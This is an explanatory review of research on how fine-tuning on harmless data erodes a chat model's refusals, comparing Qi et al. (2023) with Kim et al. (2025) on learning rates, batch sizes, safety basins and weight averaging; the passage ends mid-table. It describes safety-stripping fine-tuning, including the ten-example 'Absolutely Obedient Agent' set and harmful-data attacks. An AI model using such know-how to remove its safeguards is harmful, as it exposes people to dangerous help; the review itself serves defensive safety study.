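# Does fine-tuning on harmless data erode safety only because of poor training settings? The optimization results of Kim et al. (2025)

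## 2023 and 2024: harmless training data is found to weaken refusals

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of chat models train the model first on a very large body of text, then on good answers to requests. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Companies and researchers often train the finished model further on their own examples, for instance to turn a general assistant into a tutor. This is called fine-tuning, or benign fine-tuning when the examples contain no harmful content.

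In 2023 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This report calls that rise in harmful compliance, compared with the model before fine-tuning, safety erosion. It soon came to look like an unavoidable result of adapting a model, until *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of it to poor training settings. The erosion itself is not in dispute. As late as September 2026, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reported runs in which models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples complied with more than half of a set of harmful prompts. The dispute is about the cause, and it depends on what the early experiments measured and which training settings they used.

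### How a chat model learns to refuse

Most of the early experiments used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes their safety training. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, together with safe answers, and Meta trained the model to imitate those answers. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators pick the safer of two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chat model to score well with that second model. Finally, Meta put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the model's more careful answers, and trained it to give such answers without the line.

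In one example from the report, an early version of the model wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked for one. After the RLHF stage, the model refused and explained why.

### What one update does

The refusals have no compartment of their own. They depend on the same weights that fine-tuning goes on to change. In ordinary fine-tuning each example pairs a request with a desired answer, and a number called the loss measures how improbable the model finds the desired answers:

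loss = − sum over examples of log p(answer | request)

Training lowers this number, but the formula has no term for whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A change to the weights that makes the desired answers slightly more likely therefore lowers the loss, even if it makes those refusals much rarer.

The computer lowers the loss in small steps. It takes a handful of examples, the batch, and calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew. Then it moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

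new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

That is one update, or step. The learning rate scales how far each step moves the weights. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, also divides each weight's movement by the recent size of its gradients, so the learning rate controls step length fairly directly.

A large batch gives a steadier direction because it averages over more examples, but it needs more memory. Gradient accumulation avoids this by adding up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. The update then depends on the effective batch size, which is the total number of examples that contribute to it. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compared batch sizes from 1 to 4,096.

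An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. For a fixed number of epochs, the batch size also determines the number of updates. A dataset of 50,000 examples gives about 390 updates per epoch at a batch size of 128, and about 3,100 at a batch size of 16. So reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 without changing anything else makes the updates noisier and produces eight times as many of them.

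### Counting unsafe answers

Researchers measure safety erosion by giving the model the same harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those prompts that get an unsafe answer, so a lower rate is safer. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but the "attack" can be just a plainly worded harmful request.

One way to decide which answers are unsafe is keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry". It is fast and takes little compute, but it can pass unsafe answers and flag safe ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give an example of each error in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. One model gave working instructions for attacking a website and added that such attacks are illegal. The answer counted as safe because the word "illegal" was on the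 list. Another model, asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, wrote one explaining that the evidence shows no link. That answer counted as unsafe because it contained no refusal phrase.

The alternative is an AI judge. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only a 5 counted towards their ASR, which they call the harmfulness rate. To check the judge, four of the authors rated 400 answers themselves. When they split the scale at 3 into harmful and harmless, their agreement with the judge was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the full five-point scale it was 0.54. The judge is decent, but the 0.79 is for a split at 3, while the published harmfulness rates count only answers rated 5.

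The scoring method can change the ASR substantially. After GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, was fine-tuned on harmless data, keyword matching gave an ASR of 44.6% and the judge gave 31.8% on the same set of answers.

### The 2023 result and its settings

Much of Qi and colleagues' paper concerns deliberate sabotage, in which training on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The experiments with benign data found smaller effects, but these were harder to dismiss. Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 harmful prompts, thirty in each of eleven categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits. The training data were two popular sets of instructions and answers: Alpaca, with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, written by employees of the software company Databricks. To imitate a user who takes no precautions, they first removed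 the examples that contained safety-related phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, which left about 50,000 and 14,600. They trained for one epoch and used the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, before and after training, so that only the weights differed.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's seven-billion-weight chat model, went from 0.3% (one prompt) to 16.1% (53 prompts) after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 0.6% (two) to 12.1% (40) after Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. In every benign run, safety weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. Mixing 1,000 examples of safe answers to harmful requests into Alpaca helped only partly, leaving GPT-3.5 Turbo at 22.1%.

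Qi and colleagues suggested that refusals might weaken because the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Later work attributes more of the effect to the training data itself. Qi and colleagues also varied the training settings. The table shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after one epoch on Alpaca, as scored by the GPT-4 judge. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.3%.

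| Learning rate | Batch 16 | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 (0.00002) | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5e-5 (0.00005) | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the ASR at every batch size. Smaller batches also raised it, but the effect levels off, and at a learning rate of 2e-5 the results for batches of 64 and 128 differ by a single prompt. With 330 prompts, chance can easily shift a figure near 16% by two points, so the small differences may be noise, but the doubling is well outside that range. The influence of training settings on safety erosion was therefore published from the start, along with a guess that large, unstable updates push the weights further from where safety training left them.

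The same paper has some evidence that small batches do not weaken refusals simply by adding updates. Qi and colleagues also trained for three and five epochs at the official settings, and the ASR was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. Five epochs at the official batch size of 128 take about 1,950 updates, more than the roughly 1,560 in one epoch at a batch size of 32, yet the ASR was lower (13.0% against 20.6%). The comparison is not clean, because the longer run repeats the same examples, and Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting had made the model worse at everything, including harmful answers. Still, it suggests that the size and noisiness of the updates matter more than their number.

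Qi and colleagues warn of "reckless fine-tuning with improper hyperparameters" (training settings), but the table's headline figure of 16.1% comes from the officially recommended settings for Llama 2, a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128. With those settings, fine-tuning raised the number of unsafe answers from one to 53. Meta used the same learning rate, with batches of 64 and two epochs, when it first trained the chat model on example answers, according to *Llama 2*. Even the lowest figure in the table, 15.8%, is about fifty times the original model's rate.

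Training fewer weights did not help either. LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, gave 25.2% on Alpaca at its own recommended settings, which included a learning rate of 1e-4 and a batch size of 16. Because the method and the settings changed together, we can't tell which was responsible for the result.

Qi and colleagues also tested the Alpaca-trained Llama model on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, and scored the responses by keyword matching. The ASR rose from 0% to 5.2%. This measured erosion is about a third as large as in the headline result, although the model and the fine-tuning were the same.

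### The safety basin

If large updates are to blame, there should be some distance from the original weights within which a model still refuses. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, went looking for it by damaging models at random, with no training involved. They drew a random direction in the space of all weights and scaled it layer by layer, so that its length in each layer matched the length of that layer's own weights. Then they moved the model along it and measured the ASR at each stop:

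ASR(α) = ASR of the model with weights θ + α·d

Here θ stands for the original weights, d for the scaled random direction and α for the distance. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer has a tenth of the norm of that layer's weights. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 and scored the answers to 80 AdvBench prompts by keyword matching.

The ASR stayed at about its original level for some distance and then rose abruptly, almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the safety basin. They found one in all four open models they examined, though its width and depth varied. General ability, measured by scores on three school and university subjects, drifted up and down with no similar jump.

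Keyword matching can count a badly damaged model's gibberish as unsafe because it contains no apology. This happens with Llama-2-7B-Chat at the extremes, α = ±0.5. But its text stays fluent up to about 0.4, and at −0.25 it solved a sum correctly and also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At +0.25 it refused to write the tutorial and got the sum wrong, so the basin need not be symmetrical. A classifier trained to recognise unsafe content showed the same basin shape.

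The paper also reports a baseline for Llama-2-7B-Chat before further fine-tuning. Its ASR on AdvBench was 0.19%, or one of the 520 prompts. Peng and colleagues measured this with the model's default system prompt, which asks for safe answers. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta did the same in its own evaluations. Baselines can therefore shift with the prompt, but the difference is very small for this model on AdvBench, where Qi and colleagues used the Alpaca prompt and counted no successful attacks.

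This seems to imply that refusals persist during fine-tuning as long as the weights stay inside the basin. Larger steps move the weights out sooner, which fits the doubling in Qi and colleagues' table. On this picture, the size of the weight change matters, and the person doing the training controls much of it.

However, extending the findings from random damage to benign fine-tuning is an inference, because Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only on data that included harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples, the model left the basin and its ASR reached 95.4% on the 520 prompts. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs instead of five, the model stayed in the basin. More training on more data did less harm, so the content of the data affected the direction in which the weights moved.

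Random directions also don't represent the direction that training takes very well. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, later compared directions at equal lengths. Moving the weights some distance in nearly all random directions did no harm, while moving them in the worst direction they could find ruined the model almost immediately. The direction taken by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, on Alpaca fell in between, with a narrower and steeper-sided basin than the random directions. How far a model's weights can move without harm therefore depends on the direction.

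### What researchers believed by early 2025

These findings did little to change the general view that fine-tuning unavoidably erodes safety. In March 2025, Chen, Shen and colleagues wrote in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety", and set out a theory of the limits of the trade-off. The usual remedies added data filters, extra safety examples or special constraints on the weights, while ordinary training settings got little attention. In June, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observed that researchers usually ran such experiments once, at one fixed setting, and that earlier papers disagreed even on whether more epochs help or hurt. It also described the learning rate as generally unexplored. This is slightly unfair to Qi and colleagues, whose 2023 table covers two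 learning rates and four batch sizes. But apart from the official recipe, every setting in that table has a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, so they had shown that harsher settings make the erosion worse without trying gentler ones.

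## 2025: changing the learning rate, batch size and number of updates

In August 2025 Kim and colleagues published the missing experiments with gentler settings. They claim in the abstract that "poor optimization choices, rather than inherent trade-offs, often cause safety problems", where "often" allows for other causes. They also make the stronger claim that these problems "can largely be avoided" without special measures. Evidence that better settings remove a good part of the erosion would support the first claim. The stronger claim also requires that little erosion remains and that the model still learns the intended task from the data.

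### The set-up

Most of the experiments fine-tune all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training sets are Dolly (14,400 examples), Alpaca (49,800) and ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote to undermine a model's safety without harmful wording. These ten examples teach the model that it is an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" (AoA), which carries out every instruction.

The default run, an ordinary fine-tuning baseline, used a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch of 8 on each of two GPUs, for an effective batch size of 16. To measure safety, Kim and colleagues gave the model the 520 AdvBench prompts and scored its answers by keyword matching. OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5. The main measure of utility was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o scores the model's answers to general questions and follow-ups on a scale of 1 to 10.

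### The sweeps

Kim and colleagues then varied the training settings when fine-tuning this model and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly. Llama-3.2-1B is a newer Meta model with about a seventh as many weights.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5, 2e-5, 5e-5 | 2e-6, 5e-7, 2e-7, 2e-8 |
| Gradient accumulation steps | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

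Kim et al. report that larger batches, lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation all reduced the attack success rate (ASR), while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. For the larger model, the learning rate seems to have mattered most, since the ASR axis runs to 60% in the learning rate plot, compared with 20% for batch size and 15% for accumulation.

The table's three rows cover only two independent settings, because accumulation is another way to enlarge the batch. The accumulation sweep therefore confirms the batch-size sweep but adds no new kind of evidence.

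The effect of training for more epochs depended on the learning rate. At 5e-5, the ASR rose early and stayed high. At 2e-5, it fell with longer training, from 15.56% to 8.56%, while MT-Bench held at about 3.9. (Neither percentage matches a whole number of prompts out of 520, so both may be slightly off.) Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, later saw a similar improvement with longer training in four other models, which they trained with LoRA for five epochs. Safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and then improved. For the two largest models, with about eight billion weights each, it ended close to where it had started. A test after one epoch may therefore measure a model's safety near its lowest point.

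### The default run against the best-tuned run

Kim and colleagues compare the default run with a best-tuned run, which uses the best settings from their search. The prompt counts below are converted from their percentages.

| Training data | Run | Unsafe answers out of 520 | ASR | Mean GPT-4o rating (1 to 5) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 83 | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best-tuned | 24 | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
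| Alpaca | Default | 96 | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best-tuned | 42 | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| AoA | Default | 238 | 45.77% | 3.213 | 3.03 |
| AoA | Best-tuned | 0 | 0.0% | 1.018 | 3.03 |

The drop from 83 to 24 is far too large to be due to the choice of prompts, and the GPT-4o ratings move the same way. The result still calls for some caution because Kim and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, the settings used in the best-tuned runs, or a separate set of prompts for choosing those settings. If they picked the run with the lowest ASR on the same 520 prompts, luck would make its ASR look slightly lower than it really is.

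Kim et al.'s tables don't include the model before fine-tuning, but Peng and colleagues had counted one unsafe answer from it on the same 520 prompts. Compared with that baseline, the default run on Dolly added 82 unsafe answers and the best-tuned run added 23, so better settings removed about 72% of the erosion. On Alpaca they removed about 57%. These large reductions support the cautious claim, but the best-tuned models still gave 24 unsafe answers after training on Dolly and 42 after Alpaca, so they had lost some of their safety training.

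Other tests of the Dolly models gave mixed results. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harmful request, the ASR fell only from 57.5% to 48.85%. Without a figure for the original model, it is unclear how much of the remaining 48.85% was caused by fine-tuning. On RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how readily a model continues a text in a toxic way, the best-tuned run did slightly worse than the default (6.37% against 5.66%). It also scored lower on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (74.76 against 80.48).

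### How poor was the default?

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues write that they trained with the same setting as Qi and colleagues, with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 8. The learning rate matches, but Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for their benign runs. The default run in Kim and colleagues' comparison therefore used a setting that Qi and colleagues' sweep had already shown to be more damaging to safety.

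The two papers' similar headline figures also come from different setups. Kim and colleagues say they reduced a rate "originally stated as 16%" to under 5%. Their own starting rate, 15.96%, came from a model trained on Dolly, tested on AdvBench and scored by keyword matching. The 16.1% in the 2023 paper came from a model trained on Alpaca, tested on a different set of 330 prompts and scored by GPT-4.

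Alpaca allows a closer comparison. On AdvBench with keyword scoring, the model that Qi and colleagues trained gave 27 unsafe answers, against 42 for the best-tuned run. The prompts around the questions and the exact data may differ, so this does not show that the official recipe is safer than the tuned one. Still, on this evidence the search did no better than a recipe that was public in 2023. Much of the improvement on Alpaca may only undo the effect of a small batch.

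### Why gentler updates might preserve refusals

Kim and colleagues explain their results by proposing that a high learning rate or a small batch pulls the model out of the safety basin. They plotted the loss around the original weights and found a wide, smooth valley for benign prompts and a narrow, steep one for harmful prompts. If this is right, a model can learn a new task before it loses its refusals.

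Across Kim et al.'s fine-tuned models, the attack success rate was higher the further the weights had moved from the original. Kim et al. also added random Gaussian noise to the original weights, with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.006. At 0.004, refusals had disappeared, while the MT-Bench score was declining only slowly. Refusals are therefore more fragile than general ability, at least under random noise.

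A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the batch size limits movement. One epoch on 14,400 examples takes 900 updates at a batch size of 16, 225 at 64 and 56 at 256. Because AdamW scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, one update moves a weight by about the learning rate when successive gradients agree, and by less when they cancel out. Leaving aside rare spikes, a weight can therefore move no further than about

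number of updates × learning rate

At a learning rate of 2e-5, this comes to 0.018 for a batch size of 16, 0.0045 for 64 and 0.0011 for 256.

These figures are upper limits, so comparing them with the noise level of 0.004 does not show that small batches leave the basin while large ones stay inside. A weight moves that far only if every batch pushes it the same way at full strength, and in practice batches push in different directions. If each full step went in a random direction, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of updates, to about 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.00015. Sixteen times fewer updates would then shorten the movement only fourfold. Larger batches also have steadier gradients, which brings each step closer to its full length and partly offsets the effect of fewer updates.

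The paper's plot suggests that real movements are much smaller still, since its axis for weight distance runs only to 6. Kim and colleagues do not define the measure, but if it is the ordinary Euclidean distance over seven billion weights, a distance of 6 means a typical change of less than 0.0001 per weight. Noise of 0.004 on every weight adds up to a distance of about 335. Fine-tuning would then have damaged refusals with a shift more than fifty times smaller than the noise that removed them. Distance alone can't explain that, so the direction in which training moves the weights must matter a great deal, as Chen and colleagues also found when they compared directions at equal lengths.

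*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) casts more doubt on distance as the explanation. The study measured how well fine-tuned models kept nine older abilities, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks. It also tracked how far the weights moved during training, but none of its several distance measures noticeably separated the runs with severe forgetting from those without it. This makes distance look more like a by-product of harsh training than the cause of the damage, though it doesn't contradict the correlation that Kim and colleagues found, since the models, data and tests differ.

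Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, also lowered the ASR on Dolly, from 15.96% to 9.62%, and LoRA lowered it to 3.72%. Kim and colleagues count both results as evidence that smaller changes to the weights help preserve safety. This is doubtful for LoRA, because it restricts the form of the change but not its size.

### Did the gentler runs learn less?

A simpler explanation for the sweep results is that fewer or smaller updates change the model less. In the extreme case, with a learning rate of zero, the model would stay as safe as it was before fine-tuning but learn nothing.

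Kim and colleagues anticipated this and trained the gentler runs for more epochs. According to their plots, those runs reached similar MT-Bench scores with a lower ASR. But the extra epochs don't always make up for the lost training. In the batch-size plot for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the longest runs lasted five epochs, so a model trained at a batch size of 256 received at most about 280 updates, compared with 900 in a single epoch at 16. The gap is much wider for Llama-3.2-1B at a learning rate of 2e-8, which is a thousand times lower than the default. Five epochs at that rate can move the weights at most a two-hundredth as far as one default epoch can.

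The accumulation sweep for Llama-3.2-1B may be the fairest of these tests. The accumulation settings were 1, 5, 10 and 20, and the plot shows runs of 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs. If each setting was paired with the matching number of epochs, all four runs made the same number of updates. Kim and colleagues report that the ASR still fell as accumulation rose, which would mean that a larger batch helps even with the number of updates fixed. But in that case the runs with more accumulation also saw each example more often, and longer training at a moderate learning rate had lowered the ASR by itself.

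The larger problem is that MT-Bench measures how well the model answers general questions, which Llama-2-7B-Chat could do before this fine-tuning, rather than whether it learned Dolly. Kim and colleagues give no MT-Bench score for the untuned model, and they cite two different benchmarks with similar names as the source of the test, which makes it hard to use a score from another source. If the untuned model scores above 5, every run in their table made it worse at general questions. A run that barely changed the model would then look good on both safety and utility. The loss on Dolly examples held back from training would have shown how well the model learned Dolly, but the paper does not report it.

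The MT-Bench scores are also rather noisy. The default run on Dolly appears in two tables with the same ASR, 15.96%, but its utility is 3.88 in one and 4.46 in the other. That gap of 0.58 is larger than both the best-tuned run's advantage on Dolly (0.43) and its deficit on Alpaca (0.31). It is therefore fair to describe the tuned run's utility as similar, but not as better.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for a stricter approach, in which researchers first decide how well the model must do the new task and then compare the safety of models that reach that level. They point out that Alpaca has no standard measure of success, and they add four datasets whose answers a program can check.

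### What low learning rates cost

Later work with measurable tasks shows more clearly where learning stops. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine models from two families, including a Llama-3.2-1B, on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. They chose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out examples of the same task. For full fine-tuning, the best learning rate was close to 3e-5 regardless of model size. In a single epoch, smaller batches reached a lower loss because they allowed more updates.

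By this standard, the default run of Kim and colleagues, with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 16, had sensible settings for learning the task and poor ones only for safety. But every rate in their sweep for Llama-3.2-1B is below 3e-6, the lowest that O'Neill and colleagues thought worth trying. The lowest rate in the sweep, 2e-8, is 1,500 times below the optimum. The best rate varies somewhat with the data, but a model is very unlikely to learn much of a new task in a few epochs at 2e-8. Low ASRs at such rates are therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can be both safe and useful.

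Joshi and colleagues tested a moderate reduction in learning rate and batch size when training Llama-3.1-8B on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 128, the model's exam score rose by 9.3 percentage points, but its average on five other tests, two of them safety tests, fell by 33 points. At 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, the exam score rose by 12.1 points and the average on the other tests rose by half a point. In this case the harsher setting was worse on both measures, as Kim and colleagues describe.

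The same study's results conflict with theirs on batch size. When the learning rate was low enough to avoid severe forgetting, models trained with smaller batches learned the task as well or better, with no additional forgetting. The study averaged forgetting over all the older abilities, so refusals could still behave differently. But the results suggest that the learning rate is the setting to reduce first, and that a large batch may be unnecessary once the rate is low.

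How much less a model learns at a lower rate depends on the task. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case where the difference was large. One epoch at 5e-5 raised the score of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without chat training, from 14.7% to 44.3% on a mathematics competition. One epoch at 1e-5 raised it to only 28.7%, and a second epoch brought it to 39.0%. Extra epochs can thus make up much of the difference, as Kim and colleagues assumed, but not necessarily all of it. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that adding a third epoch at a low rate didn't fully match the results of two epochs at a higher one.

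In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when they measured safety specifically. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks with LoRA, at learning rates of 2e-5 and 2e-4. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy and a considerably larger loss of safety. One model, Mistral-7B, lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate, but it was already weak before fine-tuning, when it gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one test.

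A trade-off can therefore remain even after careful tuning. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on questions from the American bar exam, the best balance they found with ordinary fine-tuning was a gain of 23.3 points on the exam and a loss of 9.9 on the older abilities. When they limited the loss to 2 points, the gain fell to 7.3. Finding such a balance also takes many runs, and their full search tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size per task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of trial and error, which is one of their reasons for proposing a method that works with fixed settings.

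## 2025: averaging the weights during training

The method that Kim and colleagues propose is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, a running average that favours recent values. It starts from the original model. After each update, the computer blends in the latest weights:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

The number η (eta) lies between 0 and 1, and a larger η makes the average change more slowly. Kim and colleagues expect the average to keep the model close to where it started because it retains some of the original weights, which is in line with their safety-basin explanation. Unlike many earlier remedies, the method needs no examples of safe answers.

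If averaging the weights preserved refusals, that would be less direct evidence about training settings than the sweeps were. When a lower learning rate preserves refusals, the higher rate caused at least part of the loss. But a method that keeps the weights near their starting point might preserve refusals even if every ordinary setting does some damage.

### Results on Llama 2

On the 520 AdvBench prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat with EMA had an ASR of 2.70% after fine-tuning on Dolly (14 unsafe answers) and 3.08% after Alpaca (16). The best-tuned runs had given 24 and 42 unsafe answers, respectively. The difference on Alpaca is clear, but the smaller one on Dolly could be partly luck. The EMA models scored 4.33 (Dolly) and 5.38 (Alpaca) on MT-Bench.

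The two Dolly runs differ more in GPT-4o's ratings, with a mean of 1.024 for EMA and 1.338 for the best-tuned run. If GPT-4o rated all 520 EMA answers, at most three can have received the worst rating of 5, so most of the 14 "unsafe" answers did not fully comply. A sample answer in Kim and colleagues' appendix suggests how keyword matching could mislabel a refusal. Asked for a guide to making fake news, the EMA model replied "You can't create and distribute fake news" and described the damage it does. The reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases, so keyword matching would count it as unsafe.

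EMA had its most dramatic effect on the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" set, where it cut the ASR from the default run's 45.77% to 0% and raised the MT-Bench score from 3.03 to 4.62. (The paper's text gives 2.7% and 4.33 for this set, but those are the Dolly figures.) The best-tuned run had also reached 0%, but without the gain on MT-Bench.

The set's ten examples fit into a single batch of 16, so each epoch is one update. Kim and colleagues trained for one to ten epochs, depending on the experiment, so at most ten updates were enough to make the model answer nearly half the harmful prompts. At a learning rate of 2e-5, ten updates move a weight by about 0.0002 at most, which is another sign that a small shift in a bad direction can greatly damage safety.

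### Other models and disguised requests

Kim and colleagues repeated the Dolly experiment on two newer models with about three billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3. The table gives the ASR on plain harmful requests (AdvBench) and disguised ones (WildJailbreak). A-GEM is a rival method that uses safety data.

| Model | Test | Default | Best-tuned | A-GEM | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
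| Llama 7B | AdvBench | 15.96% | 4.62% | 0.58% | 2.50% |
| Qwen 3B | AdvBench | 63.46% | 13.27% | 2.50% | 3.08% |
| Phi 3B | AdvBench | 49.04% | 18.27% | 4.62% | 1.54% |
| Llama 7B | WildJailbreak | 57.50% | 48.85% | 43.90% | 37.25% |
| Qwen 3B | WildJailbreak | 83.10% | 66.70% | 54.45% | 70.55% |
| Phi 3B | WildJailbreak | 79.95% | 65.65% | 49.45% | 49.35% |

(The paper gives EMA's AdvBench result for Llama as 2.50% here and 2.70% elsewhere, a difference of one prompt.)

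On plain requests, EMA works on all three models, and its advantage over the best-tuned run is larger on the two newer models, Qwen and Phi. Better settings alone helped a great deal, but Qwen still answered 13% of the harmful prompts and Phi 18%. The claim that good settings largely avoid the problem is therefore weaker for these two models than for Llama 2.

EMA was less effective against disguised requests. The models still answered between 37% and 71% of them, and on Qwen EMA did worse than the best-tuned run. Some of this weakness may again have existed before fine-tuning. EMA preserved the models' willingness to answer harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Llama scored 80.00 on these with EMA, almost the same as in the default run, whereas tuning the settings had lowered its score.

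### Methods that need safety data, and methods that don't

Two of the alternatives, LoRA and gradient clipping, also need no safety data. On AdvBench, LoRA gave only about six more unsafe answers than EMA, while gradient clipping did much worse than both. On WildJailbreak the gap was wider (44.40% for LoRA, 37.25% for EMA), and LoRA also scored lower than EMA on the harmless lookalikes, at 73.33.

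Kim and colleagues also tried three methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. L2 regularization adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared size of the weight changes. Uniform rehearsal mixes stored examples from the earlier task, here safe answers to harmful requests, into the new training data. A-GEM uses such examples to correct the updates. It calculates one gradient from the user's data and another from the safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

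corrected gradient = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / |g_safe|²) × g_safe

To a first approximation, the corrected update no longer raises the loss on the safety examples.

| Method | Safety data | Dolly: ASR | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| L2 regularization | No | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
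| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |
| EMA | No | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

A-GEM is the safest method in this comparison, and the case for preferring EMA depends on the noisy MT-Bench scores. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found that A-GEM reduced performance much less when they tested models on the tasks the models had just learned. Four of the six authors had also worked on the EMA paper. They gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film review sentiment, or Python code.

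After ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR was 66.0% for mathematics, 6.2% for reviews and 46.4% for code. With A-GEM it was 0.9%, 1.6% and 0.4%. With A-GEM the model solved 22.6% of the mathematics problems instead of 24.8%, and it exactly matched ordinary fine-tuning on the main measures for the other two tasks. So the drop in utility that Kim and colleagues attribute to A-GEM is not a general feature of the method. However, Alssum and colleagues didn't test EMA. They also used one fixed, rather harsh setting, with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 5, so their results don't show how much A-GEM would add to a well-tuned run.

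The same study tested elastic weight consolidation, a refinement of L2 regularization that penalises changes most heavily in the weights that matter most for the safety task. The ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics was still 44.8%, and the model's score on code fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Penalising changes to the weights can evidently hinder learning without preserving the model's refusals. EMA's success is therefore more surprising, since its stated purpose is also to keep the weights near their starting point.

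### What did the averaging actually do?

Kim and colleagues trained on Dolly and varied η and the number of updates between averagings. The first four columns of the table give their settings and results. The last two columns give calculations, which are not in the paper, of what each setting would do under two possible versions of the method.

| η | Averaging | ASR | MT-Bench | Learning rate, if the average replaces the weights | Limit on movement, if the original weights are mixed in |
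|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 15.96% | 4.46 | 2e-5 | None |
| 0.01 | Every step | 10.19% | 4.00 | 1.98e-5 | 99 steps |
| 0.25 | Every 10 steps | 12.69% | 3.51 | 1.5e-5 | 30 steps |
| 0.25 | Every 5 steps | 12.12% | 3.56 | 1.5e-5 | 15 steps |
| 0.25 | Every step | 2.70% | 4.33 | 1.5e-5 | 3 steps |
| 0.4 | Every step | 0.0% | 3.29 | 1.2e-5 | 1.5 steps |

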